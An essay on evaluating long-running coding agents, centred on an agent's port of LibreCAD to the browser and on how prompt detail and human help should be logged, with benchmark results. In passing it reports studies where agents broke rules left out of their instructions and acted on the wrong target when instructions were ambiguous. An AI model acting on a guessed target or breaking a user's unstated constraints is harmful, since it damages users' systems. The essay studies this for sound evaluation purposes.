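Even with the new Qt, a click that opened a dialog stopped the program with an error about suspending without `WebAssembly.promising`, which wraps a function that JavaScript calls to enter a WebAssembly program. V8's *WebAssembly JSPI has a new API* explains that when the program suspends, the browser pauses everything the program has called since the most recent call through such a wrapper. The JavaScript outside receives a promise and keeps running.

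JSPI needs a wrapper to mark where the suspended part of the stack begins, and it isn't allowed to suspend JavaScript itself. Emscripten had wrapped `main()`, the function that starts a C++ program, but in a browser `main()` has to return soon after startup. Every later click enters the program through Qt's event handler, on a new stack with no wrapper.

The agent therefore had to mark the event handler as asynchronous with Emscripten's `emscripten::async()` option. The code the handler calls may open a dialog that waits, even though the handler itself doesn't. This required Emscripten 4.0 or later, because a bug in the earlier series made such programs crash at startup.

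Besides responding to clicks and key presses, Qt runs code when a timer expires or when the program has queued an event for itself. A dialog opened by a timer or queued event would have failed with the same error, so these needed wrappers too. If the agent had added wrappers only for mouse and keyboard input, a few minutes of clicking might not have revealed the omission.

Finally, `main()` had to change. On the desktop, it creates the application and then calls `exec()`, which runs until the user quits. In the browser, Qt normally imitates this by never properly returning from `exec()`, which keeps the application's main objects alive. Sørvig had warned that this doesn't work with WebAssembly's built-in exceptions, and described a workaround in which `main()` allocates those objects so that they outlive the function, then returns. The port takes the same general approach, with `main()` creating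 the application and leaving the browser to deliver events.

According to the model's account, dialogs, drop-down lists, colour pickers and submenus worked at any depth after these changes. This required tracing a click through the browser, Emscripten's generated code and Qt, and understanding what each needed. It also took persistence, because the program could still fail elsewhere after a correct change to one part.

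According to Emscripten, other events can still run while JSPI has a function paused, and they can change data the function needs to stay the same. Desktop programs that use `exec()` already have to handle some of these changes, so LibreCAD may be well prepared for them. But a bug of this kind could appear only after an unusual order of clicks, and opening each dialog once wouldn't reveal it.

### Four frames a second

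The first working build was also slow, drawing four or five frames a second at a usable window size. Plausible causes included WebAssembly itself, LibreCAD's drawing code and the browser's graphics.

A profile, which records where a program spends its time, pointed to almost none of them. The program spent nearly all of each frame in a single Qt function that blends one image onto another. Qt assembles the window as an image in memory before showing it. On WebAssembly, it stored that image in a format it had no fast blending code for, so it used a slow, general method three times per frame.

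The formats differ in how they store transparency. If a pixel has colour *C* and opacity *α*, and the colour behind it is *B*, the blended colour is *αC* + (1 − *α*)*B*. The browser's canvas expects *C* and *α* separately. Qt's preferred format stores the product *P* = *αC* in place of *C*, so the blend becomes *P* + (1 − *α*)*B*. This saves a multiplication for each colour, but the greater advantage here was that Qt's developers had optimised their code for it.

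The agent changed the stored image to Qt's preferred format and converted it to the canvas's format once, at the end of each frame. The frame rate roughly tripled, which implies about 12 to 15 frames a second. That is bearable for a mostly static drawing but would look jerky when the user moves around in it.

The model's explanation that the improvement came from Qt's SIMD code, which processes several values with one instruction, may not be entirely right. In 2024, Sørvig wrote that SIMD was off by default for WebAssembly and that Qt had no code written specially for it. Qt may have added some by version 6.9.3, or the ordinary code for the preferred format may be faster.

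This problem tested diagnosis more than programming. The fix was small, but the cause was in Qt's browser support, several layers below the drawing that looked slow. The agent had to measure before changing anything, then connect the name of a blending function to a pixel format chosen elsewhere.

### Opening and saving without a disk

A desktop drawing program reads files from paths on the disk, but a browser page can read only the files that the user selects. Qt has functions for opening and saving files in the browser, but they didn't work reliably in the JSPI build. Opening a drawing produced an unfilled block of memory, and saving one never started a download.

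The agent bypassed both functions with a small piece of JavaScript. When the user picks a drawing, the JavaScript reads it and writes a copy into a file system that Emscripten simulates in memory. LibreCAD then opens that copy by its path, as it would on a desktop. To save a drawing, LibreCAD writes to the simulated file system, and the JavaScript offers the file as a download.

This design is sensible because LibreCAD's code for reading and writing drawings can stay the same. The fault was easy to miss because an official function that opens a file picker but returns no data may seem to work until somebody tries to open a real drawing. The agent, or the person helping it, had to test the whole sequence and check that the file's contents had arrived.

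Other parts of LibreCAD also relied on a disk. The port bundles 47 font files and the program's hatch patterns in a 30 MB package that it loads into memory. It keeps the user's settings in the browser's storage. Qt's printing module wasn't available, so choosing Print creates a PDF through a different part of Qt and downloads it. Compression reduced the port's full download from about 70 MB to 18 MB.

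### What the late obstacles add

The best reason to treat the port as a test of long-horizon work is the order in which the problems appeared. The program was already running when the nested dialogs failed. Fixing them required dropping Asyncify and therefore changing the type of exceptions. That change required compiling Qt from source and restructuring `main()`. The event handlers then needed a recent enough version of Emscripten.

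The decision about dialogs seems to have affected file handling as well. According to the model's account, the first work on files came in the mechanical stage, but the final version bypasses Qt's file functions because they misbehave in the JSPI build. If the agent used those functions at first, the decision undid that work too, and a frozen drop-down list led to changes in unrelated parts of the program.

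To do this well, an agent has to remember why it made its earlier choices, drop the ones that no longer work and keep the rest. It can't solve the problem by changing what the program is supposed to do. In a new game, an agent could avoid nested dialogs by putting every setting on one screen, and nobody would notice, but a port of LibreCAD has to keep the program's existing preferences.

The number of reversals doesn't measure how well an agent performed, though. Qt users had reported the nesting limit long before June 2026, and LibreCAD's source code shows how it opens its dialogs. An agent that checked both at the start could have chosen JSPI immediately and avoided most of the rework. Its run would look shorter and less dramatic, but it would have shown better planning than an agent that built everything twice.

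A tester therefore needs to see the history of the work as well as the finished program. If the agent changed course, the history can show whether it found the cause itself and whether earlier features still worked afterwards. If it didn't need to, its early notes may show whether it foresaw the problem or was lucky. Magik's page gives the outcome of each decision but not enough of this history.

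### How much of the success belongs to the agent

Other people had already solved much of the hardest problem. In December 2024, the developer Stephan Bergmann built a test program with one window, one button and one dialog, and got nearly the same error about `WebAssembly.promising`. Sørvig (2024), in *Wasm*, replied that the fault was in Qt, not in Bergmann's code, and that Qt's developers hoped to have JSPI working in version 6.9 or later.

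Qt's task list also includes the build option for JSPI, the need for matching exceptions, and the need for `emscripten::async()` in event handlers that call code that may suspend. Together with Sørvig's workaround for `main()`, these items cover most of the solution the port eventually used.

The work still wasn't trivial, because the relevant facts were scattered across bug reports, mailing lists and the documentation of several projects. An agent had to find them, apply them to a large program and get the result to run. Professional programmers spend much of their time on this kind of work, but it is different from inventing the solution. The port also doesn't show how much GLM-5.2 found by searching, knew from training or worked out from the errors.

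Magik credits the "huge efforts of the Qt team" and the maturity of WebAssembly's tools for making the process easy. Magik also calls the process very hands-off, yet says that it was at the edge of what GLM-5.2 could do and needed "some guidance". Both can be true if the guidance was rare, but even a rare hint can be decisive. For example, telling the agent "the colour picker freezes" would have left it to diagnose the problem, while telling it to "switch to JSPI" would have made the project's most important decision for it.

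The case also provides little evidence about reliability. Magik reports one port by one model, with no repeat run and no other model given the same job. Another attempt by GLM-5.2 might have stopped at the frozen dialogs, and a stronger model might have finished without help.

Magik also doesn't report a test suite, so the quality of the result is uncertain. OSArch repeats a long list of features, including layers, dimensions, hatching and export to SVG and PDF, but doesn't report any tests of its own. A stronger check might resemble the one used for ZiroEDA, a browser port of the circuit-board program KiCad, written in TypeScript. *KiCad… In The Browser?* (Skyforest, 2026) reports that ZiroEDA's developer tested compatibility with KiCad's own command-line tool. LibreCAD's desktop version could be used to test the browser port in a similar way, whoever wrote the port.

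Repeating the LibreCAD port now would be a weaker test of diagnosis than it was in June. Magik's page explains the main obstacles and their solutions, and an agent with web access could read it. Newer versions of Qt may also handle more of the work automatically, since Sørvig wanted JSPI support to remove this obstacle for people porting existing programs. Anyone comparing two agents on such a job should use the same versions of Qt, Emscripten and the browser for both, because an update could make the later agent look better.

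### The FreeCAD port

After LibreCAD, Magik ported FreeCAD, an open-source 3D design program that also uses Qt. Feedbagel's *Porting FreeCAD to the browser via WebAssembly* (2026) lists the article under July 7, eight days after the LibreCAD page first appeared. The article's full title describes the project as scaling Qt desktop programs to the web.

The listing for the second port doesn't name a model or give the working time, the amount of help or any known defects, so it can't show that GLM-5.2 could repeat its success. A second port with those details could be valuable evidence, especially if the same agent had finished a harder program with less help.

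If Magik gave the agent the modified copy of Qt from the LibreCAD project, the dialog problem may have been largely solved before work on FreeCAD began. That would be a sensible way to build the program, but the FreeCAD port would then test whether an agent can reuse a solution rather than find one.

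## Writing the instruction: how much it gives away

Telling the agent to "switch to JSPI" gives away as much in the opening prompt as it does halfway through the LibreCAD port. A port therefore tests whether the agent can diagnose problems only if the instruction doesn't include the diagnosis.

Direction is how much of the solution the initial instruction specifies. An instruction can specify the goal, the design (what the program does and how it looks), the method (which tools and techniques to use) and the order of the steps. It can specify some of these and leave others open. For example, a game prompt can describe every unit and building without mentioning a programming language.

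For a port, four levels of direction cover most cases. Each level keeps what the one above it settles and adds something.

| Level | Sample instruction for the LibreCAD port |
|---|---|
| Goal only | Make LibreCAD run in a web browser. |
| Goal with acceptance tests | Make LibreCAD run in Chrome. It must open the 20 drawings in this folder and save each one so that desktop LibreCAD reads it back unchanged. Every dialog must open, close and keep its settings. |
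| Goal with a plan | Pass the same tests. Build Qt from source with JSPI, get the main window running, make nested dialogs work, then handle opening and saving. |
| Step-by-step orders | Compile Qt 6.9.3 with JSPI and built-in WebAssembly exceptions, using Emscripten 4.0 or later. Mark Qt's event handler with `emscripten::async()`. Change `main()` so that it creates the application and returns. Run the tests after each step. |

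An agent given only a goal also has to decide what counts as finished. It might support only one family of browsers, as Magik's port did in June, and a grader would have no good reason to object.

Acceptance tests settle that question without telling the agent how to pass them. SWE Refactor Bench similarly requires a Rust parser with no C left in it. This level of detail is probably best for testing long-horizon ability, because the agent still has to find the obstacles and decide what to do first. But a test's wording can still give too much away. Mentioning "a colour picker opened from the preferences" reveals the nested-dialog fault, while "every dialog" covers the same fault without revealing it.

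With the plan in the table, the agent has little diagnosis left to do, but it still has to get LibreCAD, Qt, the compiler and the browser to run together. A tester who gives step-by-step orders has also done the planning, so success mostly shows that the agent can follow instructions and repair small errors.

More direction doesn't always make the job easier, because a plan can be wrong. A plan based on Sørvig's 2024 advice about `exec()`, for example, would now create a large amount of unnecessary work. (A plan that a person supplies during the run can help or mislead in the same way, but it counts as an intervention.)

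### What the word "Minecraft" supplies

A short prompt can contain far more direction than its length suggests. Hanselman (2026), in *The danger of glamourizing one shots*, objects that the name does a lot of "semantic heavy lifting" when a one-shot Minecraft impresses someone. The name implies the blocks, the digging and building, and a look that millions of people know.

Hanselman, a programmer at Microsoft, proposes asking for Minecraft without naming it, though he doesn't report trying this. The tester could write out the rules, which would show how much of the design came from a person. If the tester left them out, the agent would probably build a different game, and nobody could fairly mark it wrong for that.

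He also thinks that naming a famous game in the prompt produces the most average version of it. He considers the hard part of programming to be making vague ideas specific and keeping the system stable as it changes, and a one-shot clone demonstrates little of either.

Removing the game's name from the prompt shows how much direction the prompt gives, but a model can still use what it remembers of the game. A model asked for "a world of cubes that the player digs up and stacks" will probably recognise Minecraft. Changing the rules would be a stronger test. For example, replacing Minesweeper's mines with watermelons changes little more than the picture, but making the watermelons burst and alter the numbers around them would require new logic.

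TecStudio's *Claude Fable 5.2 cria shooter inspirado em Gears of War* (2026) describes a playable shooter inspired by Gears of War that an agent made from a three-line prompt. The run reportedly used 8.63 billion tokens, more than 300 times the average for an attempt at a SWE-Marathon task. The agent clearly did a lot of work, but neither the short prompt nor the size of the run shows how much of the design was its own.

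Hanselman's test gives a different result for "Port LibreCAD". If the tester deletes the name and writes "make the program in this folder run in a browser", the agent loses almost nothing, because it still has the source code, which fully specifies every command, dialog and file format.

A port gives the agent the complete design, so a grader shouldn't credit the agent with any of it. The agent still has to do the diagnosis and integration, and work out how the code behaves on a host the original developers never planned for. The agent can't learn from LibreCAD's source why a drop-down list freezes under Asyncify, or why Qt blends images slowly in a browser.

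Naming the program does become a problem once someone has written up the same port, as Magik has, because an agent that searches for it finds what amounts to a plan. A tester who wants the agent to make the diagnosis itself should choose a program whose port hasn't been written up.

### What real prompts leave to the agent

In June, Deedy (2026) posted a scene that Claude Fable 5 had made from the prompt "Make a playable alpine glacial valley at sunrise". The prompt specifies the subject and the time of day, but the agent had to choose the terrain, the controls, the drawing method and what "playable" should mean. It wrote about 2,500 lines of code in roughly 30 minutes, for about $25. It also took screenshots of its work and revised it, although the quoted prompt doesn't include an instruction to do so.

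Five months later, the front-end developer Maksymilian Dendura used a 40-line prompt to have Fable 5.2 create Abyssal Garden, an underwater world in a 96 KB web page. *Claude stworzył podwodny świat. Szokuje detalami, a zajmuje 96 KB* (Bliźniuk, 2026) reports that he banned external 3D libraries, required a single file and set a performance target. Tom's Hardware's *Fable 5.2 creates an underwater world in a browser* compares Abyssal Garden to the demoscene, whose programmers make elaborate graphics and music with very little code.

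The agent still had to write its own shaders, the small programs that run on a graphics card, and generate about two million leaves and plants while keeping the scene fast. Bliźniuk reports 248 frames a second on a powerful graphics card at the highest settings and about 20 on a budget phone at the lowest. The ban on libraries made the job harder. Without it, the agent could have used Three.js, a library for 3D graphics in the browser, as Fable 5 did for its raccoon game.

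Dendura also made good results more likely by using a second agent as a visual critic. It examined screenshots and reported faults to the main model until only small flaws remained. A separate critic might also have caught the floating eyeballs that GPT-5.6 Sol missed, so Dendura deserves some of the credit for Abyssal Garden's polish.

The prompt for Artificial Analysis' *BenchGarden* is also long, but it prescribes a very different method. The agent must build a first-person Zen garden in one uninterrupted attempt. It may not ask questions, return a plan or have a separate phase for testing, review or repair. These rules make the attempts more alike, but they also restrict the checking and repairing that long work depends on. A model that looks careful under Dendura's instructions could therefore look careless under these.

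Instructions for everyday programming tend to specify other details. luma.gl's *Working with AI Coding Agents*, a guide for users of a browser graphics library, recommends that a prompt name the goal, the graphics systems to support, the installed version and a visible sign of success. This is sensible for everyday work, but in a test even a version number can give away part of the answer. For example, specifying "Emscripten 4.0 or later" would steer an agent around the bug that made earlier builds of ports like LibreCAD's crash at startup. A tester can avoid this by giving every agent the same selection of versions and letting it choose.

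Some benchmark tasks leave the agent almost no choice. In one task from *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to set permissions on a directory and produce a file that records the result. It must also carry out the prescribed configuration and validation steps, so the right file alone isn't enough. Such a task can show whether an agent follows instructions accurately, but not whether it could have planned the work.

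### Experiments that leave details out

Huang and colleagues also measured the effect of less complete instructions. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One contained all the necessary information, and the others made the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, a total of 20,160 runs.

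The table shows how often agents completed the original task, and how often they did so without breaking any of its rules.

| Version of the instruction | Completed | Completed within the rules |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 33.7% |
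| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 0.0% |

The lowest figures mainly show how unfair a grade becomes when it depends on something the agent had no good way of knowing. In one missing-goal task, the instruction identifies a file but doesn't mention that the user wants its lines counted, and the agent passes only if it counts them. When the constraints were missing, agents finished as much work as usual, but every finished run broke an omitted rule. Someone setting a port as a test has to put each requirement in the instruction or make sure the agent can discover it from the original program.

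Each run also had a limit of five minutes, so the experiment can't show whether a missing detail does more damage over several days.

An agent's guess can do harm as well as waste time. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) varied the instructions for 69 families of DevOps tasks, which involve building software and running it on servers, while keeping the environment and the safe action the same. Agents in OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex acted on the wrong target mainly when the instruction left the target ambiguous. Signs that an action could have wide effects made little difference. A port can carry the same risk if, for example, the machine has two copies of Qt and the instruction refers only to "the Qt folder".

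The closest evidence on large codebases comes from *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The paper removed one or two details from repair tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which uses real issues from software projects. Four models solved between 87% and 96% of the tasks at least once in three attempts with the full instructions, and between 69% and 79% with details missing.

The size of that drop depends partly on how the test was built. Of the 100 incomplete instructions, Pu and colleagues deliberately included 31 that earlier trials had shown agents couldn't carry out without the missing detail. Another 35 were harmless, because agents reliably worked out what was missing. The drop therefore doesn't estimate the effect of an ordinary vague request. Instructions for a port may have more harmless gaps, since the agent can look up the intended behaviour in the source code.

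Letting agents ask questions helped some models far more than others. GPT-5.2 asked a simulated user for information in 81% of its runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of its runs, and its success rate stayed at 79%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), another test based on real software issues, interaction improved performance by up to 74% over runs without it, although models had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones.

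The results of the two larger experiments seem to conflict on whether deleting a detail is worse than making it vague. Pu and colleagues found that vague wording could be especially harmful, because agents confidently assumed the wrong thing instead of noticing a gap. Huang and colleagues found deletion worse in all three categories, but nobody answered their agents' questions. They estimated that answers would have raised success with a missing goal to 36.6%, above the 31.6% for an ambiguous one. An obvious gap seems less harmful when the agent can ask about it, at least for goals.

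Evidence from shorter coding problems is mixed. *More Than a Score* (2025) reports that models did better as prompts became more specific, and sorts the details in those prompts into four groups: required behaviour, constraints, design guidance and ways of checking the result. But *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) tested ten models and found that vaguer wording had almost no net effect on the harder of two problem sets. In some cases, a model wrote correct code from the vaguer prompt but not from the better-formed one. It is therefore better to judge a prompt by which decisions it settles than by its length.

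### Publishing the instruction and comparing like with like

The level of direction can also change which model ranks first. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models in *AM-Bench* with full instructions, but came fourth and fifth on average across the incomplete versions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was last with full instructions and first when the goal was missing. Switching the harness from OpenClaw to NullClaw also raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average on the incomplete versions by 8.6 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

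Evaluators should publish the full prompt and the harness settings, and compare models only when their prompts give the same amount of direction. Many demo collections don't allow such comparisons. Fable52.games' *Fable 5.2 Games* lists 32 browser games but puts only five in its "With Prompt" category. For the other 27, visitors may not be able to tell whether the agent began with one sentence or a detailed design.

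The text of the prompt may not be enough either. In *One-shotting a Raccoon Heist game using Claude Fable 5*, Willison (2026) published a prompt that didn't specify any technology, but much of the design was in an attached image. The image described a team of raccoons robbing banks and stealing art. In Fable 5's game, the player's two crewmates only stand beside a dumpster as decoration. Someone who read the prompt without the image could easily miss that the agent had ignored part of its brief.

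Templates and add-ons can also guide the agent. Toumbourou built the disappointing June version of his nephew's fighting game from a ready-made side-scrolling template, so a fair comparison with the November version depends on whether that one also used a template. The luma.gl project offers a "skill", an installable package of guidance for agents on topics such as application design and graphics debugging. A prompt that only names the skill therefore gives the agent much more help than its text shows.

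A published test should therefore include any attached files, templates, skills and standing instructions, as well as the tools and effort setting. It should also state whether the agent could search the web or ask questions. A tester who can afford more runs can set the same port twice, once with only acceptance tests and once with a plan as well. An agent that repeatedly succeeds only with the plan can probably handle the integration but still needs someone else to do the diagnosis.

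## Counting human help during the run

An intervention is anything a person does for the agent after the run has started. An agent usually needs little help with a short demo, and a tester who dislikes the result can run the prompt again. In a port that takes days, one remark from a person can decide whether the agent finishes.

Suppose a port has 20 ordinary steps, each of which the agent gets right 98% of the time, and one hard diagnosis, which it gets right 10% of the time. If the steps are independent and the agent can't recover from a failure, its chance of finishing is 0.1 × 0.98²⁰, or about 7%. A person who supplies the diagnosis raises the chance to about 67%. Help with one of the ordinary steps would leave it at about 7%.

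People also tend to help where it matters most, because they seldom interrupt an agent that is making progress. A tester who steps in only once in a week may have solved the project's hardest problem, and nobody can know afterwards whether the agent would have solved it alone in another hour.

### A log with five kinds of help

A tester can log each piece of help as a separate entry. Each entry should give the time, the person's exact words, whether the agent asked for help, how long it had been stuck and what kind of help it received.

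Permission or access lets the agent take a step it has already chosen, such as installing a package. A fact is information about the job or its users that the agent didn't have. A bug report describes a symptom and leaves the agent to find the cause, while a diagnosis names the cause or the remedy. Written code is any change the person makes to the program, however small.

In the invented log below, an agent spends four days porting a desktop sheet-music editor to the browser, and a tester checks on it occasionally.

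| Entry | Day | What the person wrote or did | Kind of help |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | "Yes, install the compiler." | Permission or access |
| 2 | 1 | "Carry on." | Permission or access |
| 3 | 1 | "Our users have Chrome and Firefox." | Fact |
| 4 | 2 | "Playback stutters when I scroll." | Bug report |
| 5 | 2 | "It still stutters." | Bug report |
| 6 | 2 | "Carry on." | Permission or access |
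| 7 | 3 | "Sound and drawing share a thread. Use an audio worklet." | Diagnosis |
| 8 | 3 | Unlocked a folder of test scores | Permission or access |
| 9 | 4 | "Printing leaves out the last page." | Bug report |
| 10 | 4 | Corrected six lines of the page-numbering code | Written code |

Entry 7 records the most important help. The agent had already failed to stop the audio stutter, and the tester told it both the cause and the fix, which was to use an audio worklet. This browser feature runs sound code on its own thread, so drawing can't delay it.

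Now suppose a second agent finishes the same port with only entries 7 and 10, and a third with only the other eight. The third agent worked out the audio problem and wrote all of its own code, and the second did neither. Yet the second looks four times as independent if we only count messages.

A count of messages also depends on how people divide up their feedback. Willison sent two messages about the floating eyeballs in GPT-5.6 Sol's raccoon game, but together they amount to one bug report. Someone else might put three diagnoses in a single message.

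Some entries are hard to classify. "Have you checked which thread the sound runs on?" is a question, but it reveals the diagnosis. "Carry on" contains no technical advice, but an agent that had stopped for good would have failed without it. A tester who asks for guitar tablature on the third day has changed the task, so new requirements need a separate list.

A published result should give the number of entries of each kind and quote every diagnosis. "Finished with three bug reports and no diagnosis" is much more informative than "some guidance", which is all Magik reported for the LibreCAD port.

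### Rašić's browser

Few long projects come with such a log, but some accounts include enough detail to reconstruct part of one. In early October 2026, Rašić had Claude start writing a web browser from scratch, using the spare capacity of a $100-a-month subscription. By late November, the work would have cost $7,000 to $10,000 at the normal rate.

The agent may not copy code from existing browsers or reuse a finished engine. It may use general-purpose libraries, for example to decode images. It may also run a test in Chromium and reproduce the behaviour it observes. It has to record everything it draws on. The main model is Opus 5.5, which delegates easier work to the smaller models Sonnet and Haiku.

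Rašić names the websites that should work, including the BBC, Wikipedia and GitHub, and otherwise stays out of technical decisions. When the agent asks about a technical decision, it recommends an option, and Rašić always answers "do whatever you recommend", which would count as permission in a log.

After seven weeks, the browser had about 400,000 lines of Rust, plus 500,000 lines of tests, and Rašić was using it for everyday reading. On the BBC page, all 2,745 elements were within two pixels of where Chromium puts them. The browser still handles complex JavaScript applications poorly because it lacks many of the functions they need. It also loses cookies when it closes. Rašić doesn't read Rust and has never looked at the code, so its quality is unknown.

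Rašić's most notable intervention was telling Claude to work on one thing at a time, with one agent at a time. In the first few days, Claude had run many sub-agents in parallel, and they edited the same files and created conflicts that took a lot of time to resolve. The project seemed about to collapse, but the work has gone smoothly since that instruction.

Rašić calls this instruction project management and says the browser was built "completely autonomously". But the instruction identified why the run was failing and what to do about it, so the log should record it as a diagnosis, even though it had nothing to do with how a browser works. It may also have saved the project. Without it, the run would have tested whether Claude could notice that its way of organising the work was failing.

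A harness can do some of this managing itself. In January, the coding-tool company Cursor had a swarm of agents write a browser of more than a million lines in about a week. According to Willison, a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. The same month, a developer annoyed by the hype around Cursor's browser personally directed a single Codex agent for three days. The resulting browser was 20,000 lines long and could display ordinary web pages. Willison (2026) calls it really impressive in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*. Agents wrote all three browsers, but the people behind them did very different amounts of steering.

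### War of the Lance

Georg Zoeller's port of War of the Lance, a 1989 strategy game, shows why hours of attention are no better a measure of human help than messages. In *What reverse engineering and modernising an old war game tells us about…*, Zoeller (2026) describes using Qwen-3.8-Flash-Next to reverse engineer the game and port it to modern browsers. The work took about a week, mainly because the workstation's graphics memory allowed only one agent to run at a time. Zoeller considers the result a faithful reproduction of the game's rules and graphics.

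Zoeller then began turning the port into a modern strategy game. The original still ran underneath, and Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra made new 3D models. The whole project took less than four hours of Zoeller's dedicated attention, alongside a full-time job.

That figure helps people judge whether they have time for such a project, but it is weak evidence of the agent's independence, because a person could spend four hours either reading progress reports or dictating dozens of diagnoses. Zoeller has also worked on about twenty ports of old games this year and can probably recognise a common fault in seconds, while a beginner might spend longer on the project and help the agent less.

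The port and the modernisation would need different logs. During the port, the 1989 game determined what was correct, so most technical messages would count as help. Many messages during the modernisation were presumably new requests rather than help, such as adding seasons, day and night, and three phases of the moon, which took 15 minutes and cost $2.28.

Zoeller's port of Populous 2 suggests that the log should also show where one model took over from another. The game seemed hard to reverse engineer until Zoeller decided that the problem was Opus 5. If a person switches to a stronger model when a run stalls, the finished port is the work of two agents.

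### Is Shumer's shooter a one-shot game?

In some projects, the help comes from other agents. Matt Shumer, an AI investor who builds games, used Opus 5 to make a shooter in the style of Call of Duty, and other agents critiqued the game while Opus 5 built it. Everything on screen is generated code, including the textures, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 5 pushes prompt to game AI from rough color blocks…*. Shumer also developed the Gauntlet Loop, according to Axios.

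The label "one-shot" fits if it means one prompt with no human follow-up, provided Shumer sent nothing after the first prompt, but not if it means one attempt, because the critics are there to get the work revised. For example, a critic that notices bullets passing through walls gives the builder the same bug report a player would.

The critics and the instructions they follow are part of the harness, although the critics don't belong in a log of human help. "Single prompt, with critic agents" would be a fairer label. Otherwise, a reader might compare the shooter with a game that another model made without critics and credit Opus 5 with the whole difference.

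Shumer published the prompt and the source code, so anyone can check how much direction the prompt gave. But readers couldn't tell from them whether Shumer sent a message halfway through or abandoned an earlier run.

### How much help changes a score

Case studies can't show what would have happened without human help. Feng and colleagues tested this directly in *LongCLI-Bench* (February 2026). They started with 958 university programming assignments and 50 real workflows, then discarded those that Codex could already do or that were hard to grade consistently. To pass one of the remaining 20 tasks, an agent must meet every new requirement without breaking anything that already worked.

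Without help, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 16.7% of its attempts and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 15%. Three open models in the OpenHands harness passed between 5% and 7%. Most failed attempts ended well short of completion. Opus 4.6 completed less than 30% of the required steps in 38% of its attempts, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 65%.

Feng and colleagues inspected 50 failed runs and found that simple coding mistakes were rarely the cause. Agents made a superficial fix, reran the same command, got the same error and repeated this until they ran out of steps. A person watching could have ended many of these loops with a one-sentence hint. Agents also blamed the code for faults in the environment and, in longer runs, forgot earlier constraints or broke existing features.

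The experiment then gave the two leading agents several kinds of support. In self-correction, the agent saw which tests had failed and tried again, for up to three rounds in all. In another version, the agent received a plan without code before it started. In the interactive version, it could ask a person for guidance up to three times. The person explained what to do next but refused requests for code.

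| Support | GPT-5.3-Codex pass rate | Opus 4.6 pass rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Self-correction from test results | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| Plan at the start | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Answers from a person | 45.0% | 58.3% |
| Plan and answers | 50.0% | 61.7% |

GPT-5.3-Codex tripled its pass rate when it received an average of 2.7 interventions per task. With that help, it scored 28 points higher than Opus 4.6 did without any, although the two models were less than two points apart when neither had help. Undisclosed help of this size would make a comparison of two published ports worthless.

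Feng and colleagues' results don't show the contrast they describe between marginal gains from self-correction and significantly higher gains from working with people. Self-correction from test results alone raised Opus 4.6's pass rate by 38 points, and a person's answers raised it by only three points more. With 20 tasks and three attempts at each, that difference is two attempts out of 60. The plan did save time. Opus 4.6 averaged 15 minutes with it and 44 with self-correction.

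A failed test is in effect a bug report, so much of the improvement came without anyone telling the agent what caused a failure. Bug reports can therefore matter a great deal, even though the agent still has to diagnose the problem. These reports were unusually well targeted because they came from the same tests that decided the grade.

The average attempt lasted less than 45 minutes in every version, so the experiment can't show how much the same help would add in a week-long run. Both models are also several releases old, and an agent that no longer gets stuck in loops would benefit less from having a person to break them.

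### Replacing the person with a simulated user

Human helpers are expensive, and they help in different ways. *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), first released in January, replaces the person with a simulated user played by Claude Sonnet 4. Its 138 tasks are grouped into 32 scenarios, and each task in a scenario builds on the one before. A scenario takes an average of about 90 tool calls and a million tokens.

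If an agent's work scores below 60% on a task, a simulated user lists the requirements it missed and explains why, and the agent tries again. Every agent gets help under the same rule, and other researchers can repeat the test without hiring anyone.

This setup also shows which models use feedback well. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both had a pass rate of 28.1% when Li and colleagues allowed one round of feedback. With two rounds, GPT-5.2 rose to 53.1% and Gemini 3 Pro to 37.5%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 9.4%. Relative gains can be misleading, though. Kimi K2 Thinking improved by 300%, but that was a rise from two to eight of the 32 scenarios (6.3% to 25%).

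The main drawback is that the simulated user is less realistic, because it works from the grading list. In one scenario, the agent builds the board game Gomoku, and the list requires a board 640 pixels wide, give or take four. The judge noted that one agent's board was 600 pixels wide. A real player might have said that the board looked small, or not noticed. In another comment, the judge diagnosed a fault, tracing it to the function that was supposed to detect runs of stones.

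Li and colleagues checked the simulated user against people. Four experts wrote their own reasons for the missed requirements in 50 runs, and four others rated the simulated user's feedback 4.69 out of 5 for agreement with those reasons. The simulated user's reasons were evidently accurate, but the experts were also working from the list, so the check doesn't show that an ordinary user would have found the same faults.

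*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this difference matters. It compared simulated users with the people in 351 real sessions. One real user, who wanted an aiming overlay for a shooter, complained that it was "just like not updating". The simulated user told the agent which file to open and which programming mistake to correct. Across all the sessions, the model simulating this user included code in its messages at 3.46 times the rate of real people.

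Simulated users can also judge results too generously. In another example from Zhou and colleagues, a user wanted a logo and a banner for a video channel. One agent delivered the image files, and another delivered only prompts for making them elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

Similar problems appear outside programming. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less when things went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that the same agent's success rate varied by nearly nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. Testers who use a simulated user should therefore name the model and use the same one for every agent.

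*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant newer benchmark for counting help. It contains 109 tasks rebuilt from 11,260 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. Its simulated user knows what the original developer wanted and what prompted each of the developer's messages, and it stays silent by default. When four people had to pick the real user from pairs of sessions, they chose the simulated one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

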